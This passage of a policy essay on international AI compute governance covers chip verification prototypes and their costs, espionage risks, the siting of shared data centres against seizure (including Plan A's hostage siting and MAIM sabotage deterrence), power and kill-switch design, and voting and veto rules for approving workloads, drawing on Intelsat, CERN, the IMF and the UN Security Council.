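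The gap is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising on tasks, because generating the practice answers is inference. A state could generate the answers on monitored chips and do the rest of the training elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* finds that existing prototypes are loose enough for developers to work around. It estimates that stricter measures, including accounting for more than 95 per cent of all computation and wiping memory every few minutes, could probably delay developers by at least a year if adopted early enough.

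### What engineers have tested

Perrigo (2026) reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers is working on this technology. Amodo Design, a hardware firm, is building prototypes for the *AI 2040* plan and has graded the 17 pieces of engineering that its approach needs. According to *Fides*, an open-source software project based on the plan, Amodo found only four under way and rated most of the others "not started" or "not on track".

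| Component | Test or existing use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to record stock-exchange traffic in Frankfurt | They work commercially, but their job there is not to resist a hostile state |
| Active warden | Researchers at Rice University built one on a programmable switch | It removed hidden channels at high speed; nobody has built the fixed-circuit version that a treaty would probably need |
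| Exact re-running | Cankaya emulated the arithmetic of a small language model, Qwen3 4B | It worked as a proof of concept, without attention to speed |
| Memory wiping | Amodo tried filling memory with data and quizzing the machine about them | By its figures, a full rack would take about 24 hours, with more than 100 terabytes left unwiped |

The contributor to the plan suggested keeping the solid-state drives outside the racks, which by Amodo's figures would cut the wiping time to about 43 minutes. That is still much longer than the few minutes between wipes under the stricter measures.

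Exact re-running is hard because chips round sums slightly differently when they add the same numbers in a different order. One critic of Cankaya's system argues that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would prevent an exact match, and that keeping a whole fleet exactly repeatable would require endless re-engineering. But DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, two AI developers, already use repeatable software for production training runs. Repeatability would also be easier to achieve for partners who buy one kind of chip and approve every program than under a treaty covering every data centre in two countries.

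The separate tests give little evidence of how well the complete system would withstand a state's best hackers. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya proposes starting with a demonstration on machines that do only inference. The tools were not ready for use as of 1 December 2026, according to David (in Somerville, 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification*). A treaty that stopped training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A joint facility that opened before the tools were ready would depend mainly on its guards and paired technicians.

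### What the checks would cost

Cankaya aims to keep the added equipment below 10 per cent of the cost of the machines it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent. For a $4 billion cluster, that means less than $400 million, and ideally less than $40 million. Nobody has built the system, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus a modest sum for parts.

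Some running costs are easier to estimate. Thinking Machines reports that repeatable software reduces its performance by about 5 per cent. The re-runs should take little compute because the samples are small. Norland would also have to store all the data behind the fingerprints for as long as Sudmark might ask about it, and pairing technicians from two states would roughly double the labour for every repair.

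Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the auditing room. They would let Norland prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it had run a particular computation. In one test, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* calculates that, at that rate, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If no proofs failed, Sudmark could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of requests broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance. The contributor to the *AI 2040* plan had heard from specialists that long requests could multiply the computation required by a further factor of thousands, though the assessment's author disputed this.

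### Reassurance and espionage

The access that would let Sudmark's staff catch Norland cheating would also let them study its models, methods and suppliers. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side, but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states will go on arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

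Shah and Feldman say that more than 90 per cent of public data centres rent space to several companies at once, and that an American company may be training its best models inches from a Chinese company's servers. Besides tampering with hardware, a neighbour may be able to exploit flaws in shared software or cooling systems to see another tenant's data or disrupt its work. They give no example of a Chinese tenant doing this, and argue from opportunity and motive. They recommend screening staff, vetting hardware and, at the very least, finding out who the neighbours are. Partners in a joint facility would know who their neighbours were from the start, but the neighbour would be a government with an intelligence service, and it would have a right to be in the building.

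Separate compartments would reduce the exposure. Each state could run its private workloads in its own section, which the other's technicians would enter only in pairs and only for a particular repair. They would see racks and cables but no screens. The auditing room would similarly protect data by letting Sudmark check a workload without reading it. But compartments would also make cheating easier to hide, so the partners would have to rely more on the taps.

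Neither compartments nor sealed rooms would stop every leak. Shielding and jamming might hold secret transmissions to about a kilobit a second. At that speed, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to get out, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. A technician who understood the method could also simply remember it. (Insiders who steal the weights themselves are a separate problem.)

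The partners could also ban military work from the site, so there would be no war plans or weapon designs to steal. Vaynman and Volpe's objection that AI inspections would expose military secrets is weaker for a new building than for a country's existing laboratories. But the ban would leave each state's military chips outside the facility, where the other state could not check them. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A general-purpose model trained for civilian use may also still help an army.

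*Plan A* would instead make the research public. As Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice*, anyone could see roughly anything that an AI researcher could see and run any experiment that a researcher could run. A rival's staff would then have few research secrets left to steal. But customers' data would still need protection, and the state with the better methods would have to give up its lead before it knew whether the agreement would last.

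## Location and physical design against seizure

Locks, guards and network taps no longer protect a shared facility once soldiers have seized it, and the host state can usually get there first. Partners worried about seizure can choose a site where the state best placed to take the machines has little to gain from them. They can also design the facility so that it soon stops working unless both partners help run it.

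### Four possible sites

Norland and Sudmark could put their facility on one partner's territory, as in the earlier example, or in a neutral country. They could also build two equal facilities, one in each country. A fourth option is hostage siting, where each state keeps its own data centres but places them where its rival could quickly seize or destroy them. The times in the table are rough guesses for an attacker that has prepared and faces no resistance except from guards.

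| Site | Who can seize it | How fast | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner's territory | The host | Hours | Withhold their keys, impose sanctions or attack the host's own soil |
| Neutral country | The host, or either partner by invading | Hours for the host, days for a partner | Withhold their keys, help expel an invader or destroy the site |
| Matched facilities | Each state can seize the one on its soil | Hours | Seize their own facility and race |
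| Hostage siting | The nearby rival or the host country; the owner already runs the site | Hours to days | If the owner cheats, the rival can block or destroy the chips |

If Norland seized the facility on its coast, Sudmark would have to attack Norland itself to stop the machines by force. Once the locks were open, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 12 days, so Sudmark would have only that long to decide whether to go to war.

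A neutral host should be a country that can do little with the chips. Kazakhstan is an acceptable host for the IAEA's fuel bank because it has no enrichment plant. A country without advanced AI developers would gain little from 100,000 locked chips, though it could hold them for ransom. The greater danger is seizure by the partner with stronger forces nearby. A small country cannot keep out a great power, so a neutral site protects both partners only if both could reach it about equally fast.

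The host also risks an attack on the shared facility by a third state hostile to either partner. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

Placing matched facilities in rival states follows the 1946 consultants' plan to spread atomic plants among rivals. With 50,000 chips each, Norland and Sudmark would need about 23 days for the same run. If Norland seized its facility and Sudmark seized its own two days later, Norland would be only two days ahead. But this balance would depend on both states breaking the locks at about the same speed. If Norland had secretly found a flaw in the locks and Sudmark had not, Norland's lead could be months.

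### How a hostage supports a promise

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that ancient rulers exchanged hostages to make their promises believable. He saw nuclear deterrence as a modern version, in which each side's missiles can reach the other's population. A ruler who breaks a promise backed by hostages loses something he values and cannot protect.

Oliver Williamson, another economist, applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Suppose a supplier builds a specialised plant for one customer, and nobody else would want the plant if that customer cancelled. The customer can reassure the supplier by posting a bond equal to what the supplier would lose, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels. The customer will then cancel only if it gains more from doing so than the supplier loses. The bond also helps the supplier choose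 its customers, because those who expect to cancel will be reluctant to post one.

Williamson pointed out that whoever holds a hostage may want to keep it. For example, a supplier holding a bond may try to provoke a cancellation so that it can keep the bond. He illustrated this with a king who loves his two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. The king should send the plainer one, because her captor is less likely to want to keep her. A good hostage is therefore very valuable to its owner but almost worthless to its holder. AI chips meet this standard only if the holder cannot run them.

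A state's exposed data centres deter it from breaking the agreement only if its rival is likely enough to destroy them. Let *G* be what the state would gain from a successful breach, *H* the value of the data centres, and *q* the chance that the rival destroys them before the breach succeeds. Breaking the agreement is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qH*. Deterrence therefore requires *q* to exceed 50 per cent if *G* equals *H*, and 83 per cent if *G* is five times *H*. The data centres deter least when a state believes that winning the AI race is worth almost any loss.

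### *AI 2040*'s sites in Mongolia and Canada

The most detailed proposal for hostage siting is in *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, they would then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country could send auditors to inspect the other's machines. Other auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips also went to these sites. Existing companies would keep training and selling models under a capability limit that the two governments would raise together.

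Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, describes an arrangement in which the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China detected an American breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres in Mongolia. The United States could respond to a Chinese breach in the same way in Canada.

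The AI Futures Project calls this threat "mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with AI 2027 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, presents it as a way to make progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would destroy the computing power added since it began. Each would keep a reserve of stored chips that the threat didn't cover, in the same proportions as before the deal. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 80 per cent of the reserve, China 8 per cent and everyone else 12 per cent.

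Destroying only the chips would not be enough, because a defector with intact factories could soon replace them. *Plan A* therefore puts chip factories and the robot industry in special economic zones that the rival could also destroy. Among the AI Futures Project's supplements, *Verification Plan* covers the checks, *Security in Plan A* covers the protection of the sites, and *Deal Decline* covers the ways the agreement might fail.

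This arrangement comes close to joint control of every major data centre in both countries. Each state would own and operate its machines but could not keep them running without the other's consent. That consent would cover use of the chips in general, not each workload, so the governments would still have to negotiate which kinds of research to forbid.

The "continue" messages restrain the owner of the chips better than someone who captures them. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so American troops could reach the sites only by crossing the territory or airspace of one of them. China could capture the machines as well as bomb them, and it would already control the messages they need to keep running. Forethought's account doesn't mention requiring regular permission from Washington as well. If the chips did require it, China would gain much less by taking them, and they would be closer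 to Williamson's ideal hostage.

Electricity would be another difficulty. A LessWrong reader objected that Mongolia's grid has a capacity of only about 2 gigawatts, according to a chatbot, and that training a single leading model had taken about 1 gigawatt. The AI Futures Project replied that AI would need new power stations by then anyway, which could be built in Mongolia.

An awkward location can be affordable if the facility and its power stations are built quickly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Land and labour make little difference, because most of the money goes on computer equipment that costs about the same everywhere. In the same analysis, an 18-month delay caused by fighting in the Middle East drops the United Arab Emirates to fourth place as a site for data centres.

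The host countries would also have to agree. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that the plan treats them as convenient geography instead of sovereign states that would bargain over money, access and security guarantees. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the commentator Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily hit it. Zvi thinks this would be one of the easier problems if the economics worked. But money may not settle it, since Canada and Mongolia would be accepting in advance that a neighbour might bomb their territory. A host that felt cheated could also send its own police into the sites before either superpower reacted, and then use the sites as leverage.

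### Could the rival strike in time?

Davidson's critique begins with the computing power *Plan A* would accumulate while holding back better algorithms. The total would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Accumulating more chips under the agreement would therefore leave the other side less time to destroy them.

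Forethought also expects a competent defector to prepare by tampering with the checks, secretly disabling the shutdown mechanisms on its chips and gradually copying out weights and research. It could then disrupt the rival's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Even if the rival destroyed the site a few days later, the defector would keep what it had copied and start the next race with a lead.

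Keeping the owner's forces far from the site would reduce one of these dangers, and Davidson suggests banning them from anywhere near the host country. American sites in Mongolia would already be far from large American bases. The nearest country with such bases is South Korea, whose capital, Seoul, is about 2,000 kilometres from Ulaanbaatar, and the direct route crosses China.

A third advanced power would complicate the arrangement. Suppose Europe reached the AI frontier and put some of its data centres within American reach and the others within Chinese reach. The United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones it could not reach itself, and China might have a secret understanding with Europe.

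Davidson worries most about whether the rival would carry out its threat. In nuclear deterrence, the United States refrains from attacking Russia because Russia would hit back. The same fear would work against *Plan A*. If the United States cheated, China might hold back from destroying American data centres because it would then lose its own. If the factories and robots were destroyed too, the two countries would lose most of their physical economies, and companies would lobby hard against carrying out the threat.

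China would also come out of the exchange relatively weaker. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 per cent, less than a two-to-one advantage. After mutual destruction, the reserves would leave the United States with ten times China's computing power. A Chinese leader would therefore give the order only if they feared uncontrolled AI more than American dominance.

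*What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls compute destruction the plan's most elegant idea, but points to the AI Futures Project's own appendix on how the plan could fail. In one example from the appendix, a leader becomes convinced that it is time to scale up and dares the rest of the world to stop him. The monitoring works perfectly, and the outcome depends on how other countries respond.

These doubts compound. If a rival has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a breach in time, a 90 per cent chance of being able to destroy the site and a 70 per cent chance of choosing to, *q* is only about 57 per cent. In the earlier calculation, that is enough to deter a state that would gain as much as its data centres are worth, but not one that hopes to gain five times as much.

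As a drastic remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval. This would avoid hesitation, but nobody could call off an attack launched by mistake. He prefers to begin by limiting the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, so that there would be less to destroy and an intelligence explosion would take longer.

### Pre-emption and false alarms

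Friedman fears the opposite failure, that one side might destroy or seize the data centres when nobody has broken the agreement. He argues that exposing sites deliberately encourages pre-emption, seizure, sabotage and hasty destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear forces deter because enough would survive a first strike to retaliate. An exposed data centre would not survive, so its owner would feel pressure to use it before losing it.

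Schelling's distinction between exposing a country's people and exposing its weapons helps show how far this objection applies. Exposed missiles give each side a reason to fire before it loses them, but if both sides' missiles are safe, neither gains by firing first because the other can still retaliate. Under *Plan A*, the missiles that would destroy the data centres could be kept safely elsewhere, so a state that was keeping the agreement would gain little security by attacking first, since it would lose its own data centres in return.

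But a data centre in the middle of a forbidden training run is a potential weapon. Its owner has strong reason to finish the run quickly and to disable the rival's machines as soon as the rival finds out, and Davidson expects a defector to plan for this. A state that suspects its rival of such a plan may strike before it is certain. Friedman's objection is therefore most serious if AI can bring a sudden military advantage, which is also when the agreement matters most.

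States could also destroy the data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on LessWrong, and the discussion below it suggest that China might cripple everyone's computing if its economy depended less on chips than America's did. China might also fear that an unstable American president would cripple everyone's computing. The storage reserves give the United States a motive too, because they would restore its ten-to-one lead if the data centres were destroyed.

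The essay adds that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas a dangerous training run gives no such clear sign. A panel of experts would have to decide whether one was under way, and AI experts often disagree.

Even good checks would produce mostly false alarms if breaches were rare. Suppose a breach occurs once in ten years and the checks always catch it, but they also raise a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Ten years would then bring three or four false alarms and one real one, so a government that bombed at the first alarm would probably be bombing an innocent partner.

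The AI Futures Project has replied mainly to other objections. In response to the LessWrong essay's complaint that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes, one of the plan's authors wrote that transparency and the threat of destruction would still be a significant improvement on the present, and invited better proposals. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, ridiculed the choice of Mongolia and Canada in a longer attack on the plan. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that passage by explaining why China might want a deal and how the race would become more manageable, but it does not defend the sites.

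The "continue" messages could make false alarms much less dangerous if governments withheld them before resorting to missiles. China could respond to a suspicious reading by letting permission expire, then sending auditors to investigate. If the alarm was false, the United States would lose a few days of work. If the data centre kept drawing full power after its permission expired, China would have far clearer evidence of a breach than an expert's opinion about a training run. These steps would take time, though, and Davidson estimates there might be very little of it by 2040.

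Zvi reports that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that the plan would let any one of two to five powers trigger a worldwide shortage of computing. Buterin considers this better than letting powerful states cut off the people they dislike while exempting themselves.

### Sabotage without shared sites

States could also threaten one another's data centres where they already stand. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state came close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. States would not try to build such a system because they would expect this sabotage.

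*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* sets out the case for encouraging states to sabotage threatening AI projects. States will do this whether or not anyone approves, so governments should prepare to do it well and tell their rivals in advance what would provoke them. If no country could build superintelligence alone without being attacked, development would have to proceed on terms that the major powers at least tacitly accepted. That would slow development and keep one country or company from dominating the rest.

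The proposal depends on detecting a dangerous project in time. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that this is harder than proponents acknowledge, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical. Their doubts have some historical support. A commenter on *AI 2040* noted that some Americans seriously advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but the United States never fought one. The commenter expects states to interfere with each other quietly, below the level that would provoke retaliation.

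One of MAIM's authors described MAIM as the general form of *Plan A*'s threat, and the AI Futures Project agreed to add a footnote crediting it. Hostage siting would strengthen the threat. Auditors would watch the machines from inside, and the rival could withhold permission before it used force. The target would also be closer and outside the owner's homeland. An attack on a data centre in Mongolia, unlike one in Texas, would not be an attack on American soil, though it might well kill American staff.

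MAIM has the advantage of needing no treaty, new buildings or willing host. But it also gives each state reason to bury and defend its data centres and hide their activity, which would make both sabotage and later inspection harder. A jointly owned building avoids some of this because both partners know where it is and what it contains. If Sudmark destroyed a shared cluster worth $4 billion, it would lose its own $2 billion share along with Norland's. The prospect of that loss would make Sudmark more hesitant to attack, which would reduce the risk of it acting on a false alarm but also slow its response to a real threat.

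### Electricity, cooling and spare parts

The partners could make a seized building less useful by bringing its electricity from somewhere the host does not control. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling. If that power reached Norland's coast by cable from Sudmark, Sudmark could still cut it off after Norland expelled Sudmark's staff.

Norland would then need another source of power. Large diesel generators produce about four kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so the cluster would use about 900,000 litres a day, or 30 road tankers' worth. A 12-day run would take nearly 11 million litres and about 60 generators of 2.5 megawatts each. A state could arrange this, especially if it had bought the generators beforehand, but the generators and the queue of tankers would probably be visible in satellite images. If Norland's own grid had a high-voltage line nearby,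 its engineers could connect the building to that instead. The cable would therefore give Sudmark much influence only if the site were far from such lines.

Ordinary data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails. In a shared facility, the same equipment would let the host keep running the machines after its partner cut the power. The partners could leave out the generators and install only enough batteries for the machines to save their work and shut down safely. That would be enough for training runs, but models that serve hospitals or banks need a steadier supply, which is another reason to house those models in a separate building.

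Cooling could give a partner a faster way to stop the machines, because densely packed chips overheat within minutes without it. If Norland controlled the electricity and Sudmark the cooling, either could halt the facility without access to the chips. Electricity can come from hundreds of kilometres away, but piping chilled water far is uneconomical, so the cooling plant would have to be near the building, where Norland's soldiers could seize both the plant and the building. Split control of cooling is therefore useful in disputes while the partners are still on site, but much less useful after a seizure.

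Withholding spare parts would give the partners slower leverage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) found that American data centres depend on important components made in China, so even a technologically advanced host may be unable to maintain its machines alone. But an embargo would not stop a short run. Even if each of the 466 interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 run had permanently destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost less than 3 per cent of its chips in 54 days, and less than 1 per cent in a 12-day run. Over several years, an embargo could reduce a host's computing capacity, as long as the partners kept few spares on site.

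All these measures affect only the building they serve. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful AI system runs across many computers and cannot be shut down by unplugging any one of them. If Norland had already copied the model to other data centres, cutting power to the coastal site would achieve little.

### Distance from cities and chips that destroy themselves

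"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), recommends building data centres far from population centres. An attack would then kill fewer people, which would make the threat of one more believable and might make retaliation less severe. A remote site would also have fewer neighbouring buildings in which to hide a radio receiver, and its guards would notice an approaching convoy more easily.

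A remote site can favour either partner. Norland's soldiers might need a day to reach a desert site instead of an hour to reach one on the coast, but they would still arrive long before Sudmark's. Such a short delay is useful only if Sudmark can act during it, for example by having its staff revoke permissions, erase the keys to stored weights or disable the chips.

Erasing the encryption keys should be the first response to an attempted seizure. It takes a moment and makes the model weights in the building unreadable, but it leaves the chips intact. The partners would need backup keys elsewhere, split so that neither could use them alone. Without backups, they could lose months of work to a false alarm.

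Destroying the chips would do more to prevent a new training run. The tamper-responsive cases described earlier could do this automatically when someone forced them open. A device that destroyed chips whenever it lost contact with Sudmark would be much riskier, because a storm that damaged a cable could destroy a $4 billion cluster. It would be safer if a lost connection only locked the chips and destruction required physical signs of a break-in.

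Staff who could destroy the machines by hand would need to act before the host's soldiers stopped them. A surprise night raid might leave them only minutes, and the host could bribe or threaten them beforehand. Automatic devices do not have these weaknesses, but the host could study them in advance. The partners could use both staff and automatic devices, with each state designing its own device and either device able to disable the chips alone. The second device would make a successful seizure less likely but an accident more likely, so the partners would have to decide which they feared more.

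## Voting and veto rules for approving workloads

Locks and guards can enforce a decision about a workload, but the partners have to reach that decision first. The main complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the July 2026 essay that doubted *Plan A*'s alarms, is that the plan has almost nothing on how governments would jointly permit or forbid a particular use. The essay calls it half a deal because it does have pages of detail on how governments would watch every chip and how each could destroy the other's.

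The critic cites an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way to build models that keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because safety checks rely on studying a model before its release, and these models could gain new abilities afterwards. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping accepts a ban that also applies to the United States. The scenario's general rule is that a practice becomes illegal everywhere once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe.

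The critic replies that states sign agreements to avoid this kind of contest. Dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, is supposed to allow outcomes that the balance of power alone would not. A government that is about to let its rival destroy its most valuable investments will want to know what happens between the first complaint and a missile strike. The critic doubts that the lack of a procedure for this is an oversight, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would happily give a third country the casting vote.

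One co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure the plan should impose and still thought its choice was the best one. The co-author expected nations to muddle through case by case, with better information than they have now, and said the team might work on a governance structure later. The critic was not persuaded, arguing that leaders would refuse to sign without rules because putting their economies at a rival's mercy is a definite danger, while AI takeover is a diffuse and uncertain one. The critic also expected China to object to any body that could outvote it.

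The rules for a jointly controlled facility must specify how many signatures are needed to approve a workload, because the engineers who build the lock need to know that number. A treaty that leaves each country running its own machines may be able to leave it open.

### Counting signatures

Suppose *n* states have one vote each and a workload needs the approval of *k* of them. Any *k* states can approve any workload, and any *n* − *k* + 1 states can block one, because only *k* − 1 states remain. Raising *k* by one to make approval harder therefore also reduces by one the number of states needed to block a workload.

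The last two columns of the table use invented odds. Each state is assumed to refuse one harmless application in ten, to have a one in ten chance of being willing to join a forbidden run, and to decide independently of the others.

| Rule | States needed to run anything | States needed to block everything | Harmless workloads approved | Chance that enough states would collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
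| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 81% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 97% | 2.8% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 97% | 0.02% |

Requiring five of seven votes looks best because it would approve nearly all harmless workloads and would rarely let a conspiracy succeed. Requiring all seven votes would be safer still, but it would approve only 48 per cent of harmless workloads.

Real states do not decide independently, though. If four of the seven members are Norland's allies, Norland can run any workload over Sudmark's objection. The two-of-three rule has a similar defect, because whichever rival the third member supports can override the other. Of the rules in the table, only the two-of-two rule guarantees each rival a veto.

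The partners could add members and preserve each rival's veto by naming both rivals in the voting rule. For example, a workload might need approval from the rivals, Norland and Sudmark, and from any three of five other states. Either rival could then block it alone, and any three of the other five states could block it together.

### Weighted votes

Large states that pay most of the bill seldom accept the same voting power as small ones. Suppose the United States holds 40 per cent of the votes in an AI facility, China 25, the European Union 15, and a group of other countries that vote together 20. A member can block a workload alone if everyone else's votes fall short of the approval threshold.

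| Votes needed | Who can block alone | Smallest groups that can approve |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Nobody | The US with any one other member; China, the EU and the others |
| 65% | The US | The US and China; the US, the EU and the others |
| 80% | The US; China | The US and China with either the EU or the others |
| 90% | Every member | All four |

America, with 40 of the 100 votes, can veto a workload if approval requires more than 60 per cent. China, with 25, can do so only if approval requires more than 75 per cent. Negotiators choosing between thresholds of 70 and 76 per cent would therefore be deciding whether China has a veto. At 80 per cent, China's 25 votes give it as much power as America's 40, because nothing passes without both countries.

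Under a 65 per cent rule, the United States could block the Chinese company's continual learning project by itself. If an American company had made the discovery and China objected, the United States could still win approval with the votes of the EU and the others. China would therefore have little reason to put its chips under such a rule. A threshold above 75 per cent would let either country block a project alone, but it would also lead to more deadlock.

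The rules for counting votes can also change who controls a decision. In Forethought's nine-founder project, votes follow shares, and major decisions such as deploying a model need two thirds of the votes. The United States has 52 per cent and the other founders have 15 per cent between them, which together is just enough. But companies may buy some of the 23 per cent reserved for later investors, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone. In Forethought's summary, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but the voting clause in its draft treaty omits this requirement.

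### Intelsat, CERN, the IMF and the Security Council

Governments have tried most of these rules before. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review of the scholarship, describes a trade-off between the difficulty of reaching decisions and the risk of being outvoted. Majority voting lets a body act quickly, but states that expect to lose votes stay away. States join readily when decisions require unanimity, but then find it hard to get anything done. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security are more likely to require unanimity.

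Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought takes as its model, began with voting rules that favoured speed. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, which meant some European support. According to Forethought, if 60 days passed without agreement on a budget, a contract or a launch, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously, and Intelsat had its first satellite in orbit within a year.

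The allies had accepted these terms on condition that everyone would renegotiate them. The permanent agreement of 1971 (published in the United Nations Treaty Series) based votes on each member's use of the satellites and capped any one governor at 40 per cent. A substantive decision needed either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. A member with 40 per cent could stop a proposal from passing the first test alone, but needed three other governors to stop it from passing the second.

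Members could leave Intelsat with three months' notice, and they could build separate satellites without leaving. They had to consult Intelsat about commercial ones, but it could only make recommendations, and the agreement did not apply to satellites used solely for national security. Rival domestic and regional systems followed in the 1970s and 1980s. These were commercial competition for Intelsat, which sold telephone links, but a compute facility meant to restrain its members could not leave them as free to run chips outside it. Basing votes on use would also be a mistake at such a facility, since the state that ran the most workloads would gain the most say over what to run next.

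Each CERN member state has one vote, however much it pays. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires a simple majority for most questions, two thirds of all members for large new programmes, and unanimity to admit a new member. CERN avoids much deadlock by letting states opt out. Each member chooses which programmes to join, pays only for those and generally votes only on those. It can leave a programme by giving notice once any minimum period is over. A physicist whose government stays out of one accelerator loses little, and the other members lose only that government's contribution. But letting states opt out of a limit on AI training would defeat the limit's purpose.

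A member's voting power in the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, depends largely on its quota, the sum it contributes. The articles of agreement, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, require 85 per cent of the votes to change any quota. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so no quota can change without its consent. The original articles, printed in the US Statutes at Large, required only four-fifths of the votes, so that share alone could not have blocked a change.

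In 2010 IMF members agreed on a reform that would shift some votes towards rising economies. A majority had approved it by April 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015), but the United States had not, because its law requires Congress to consent. The reform took effect only in 2016. Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* reports that a later round raised everyone's quotas by half but left voting shares unchanged, although many countries had demanded a reallocation. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* explains that reallocation is difficult because the shares must add up to 100 per cent, so raising one country's share means lowering another's.

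The IMF handles ordinary business faster than decisions that need special majorities, because its board seldom takes formal votes and many decisions need only lower majorities. Members are free to leave, but expelling one takes 85 per cent of the vote, according to an IMF list of special majorities, so the United States can also block its own expulsion. An AI facility with a similar rule could not expel a partner that had a veto, even though that would be the partner it most needed to discipline. Its members would also have to agree at the start on how to adjust the votes as their economies and chip stocks changed, because a member with a veto would be unlikely to give it up later.

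The UN Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes to pass a decision, and any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive one. The great powers insisted on the veto, and smaller countries insisted on the high majority, so the five still need the votes of four of the ten elected members, and seven elected members can block a resolution together. Forethought describes the result as "gridlock by default". The Council can act within hours when the five agree, but may not act at all when they disagree. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but a permanent member has little need of one because it can veto sanctions against itself, which Baruch complained about in 1946.

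None of these bodies had to make decisions as quickly as approving training runs would require. Intelsat's governors had to meet at least four times a year, and CERN's Council at least once. Intelsat had six months to give its opinion on a member's separate satellites. In that time, Norland's 100,000 chips could complete 15 consecutive training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

### Different votes for different workloads

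A facility that handles thousands of workloads cannot ask its member governments to vote on each one. One solution, modelled on the IMF's two special majorities of 70 and 85 per cent, is to require a larger majority when a mistake would do more harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sorts training runs by size into unrestricted, supervised and forbidden categories. A shared facility with seven members might use a scheme like this one.

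| Workload | Votes to start | If the deadline passes without enough votes | Votes to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model from an approved list | None | It runs | Five |
| Safety tests on a declared model | Four | It runs after three days | Three |
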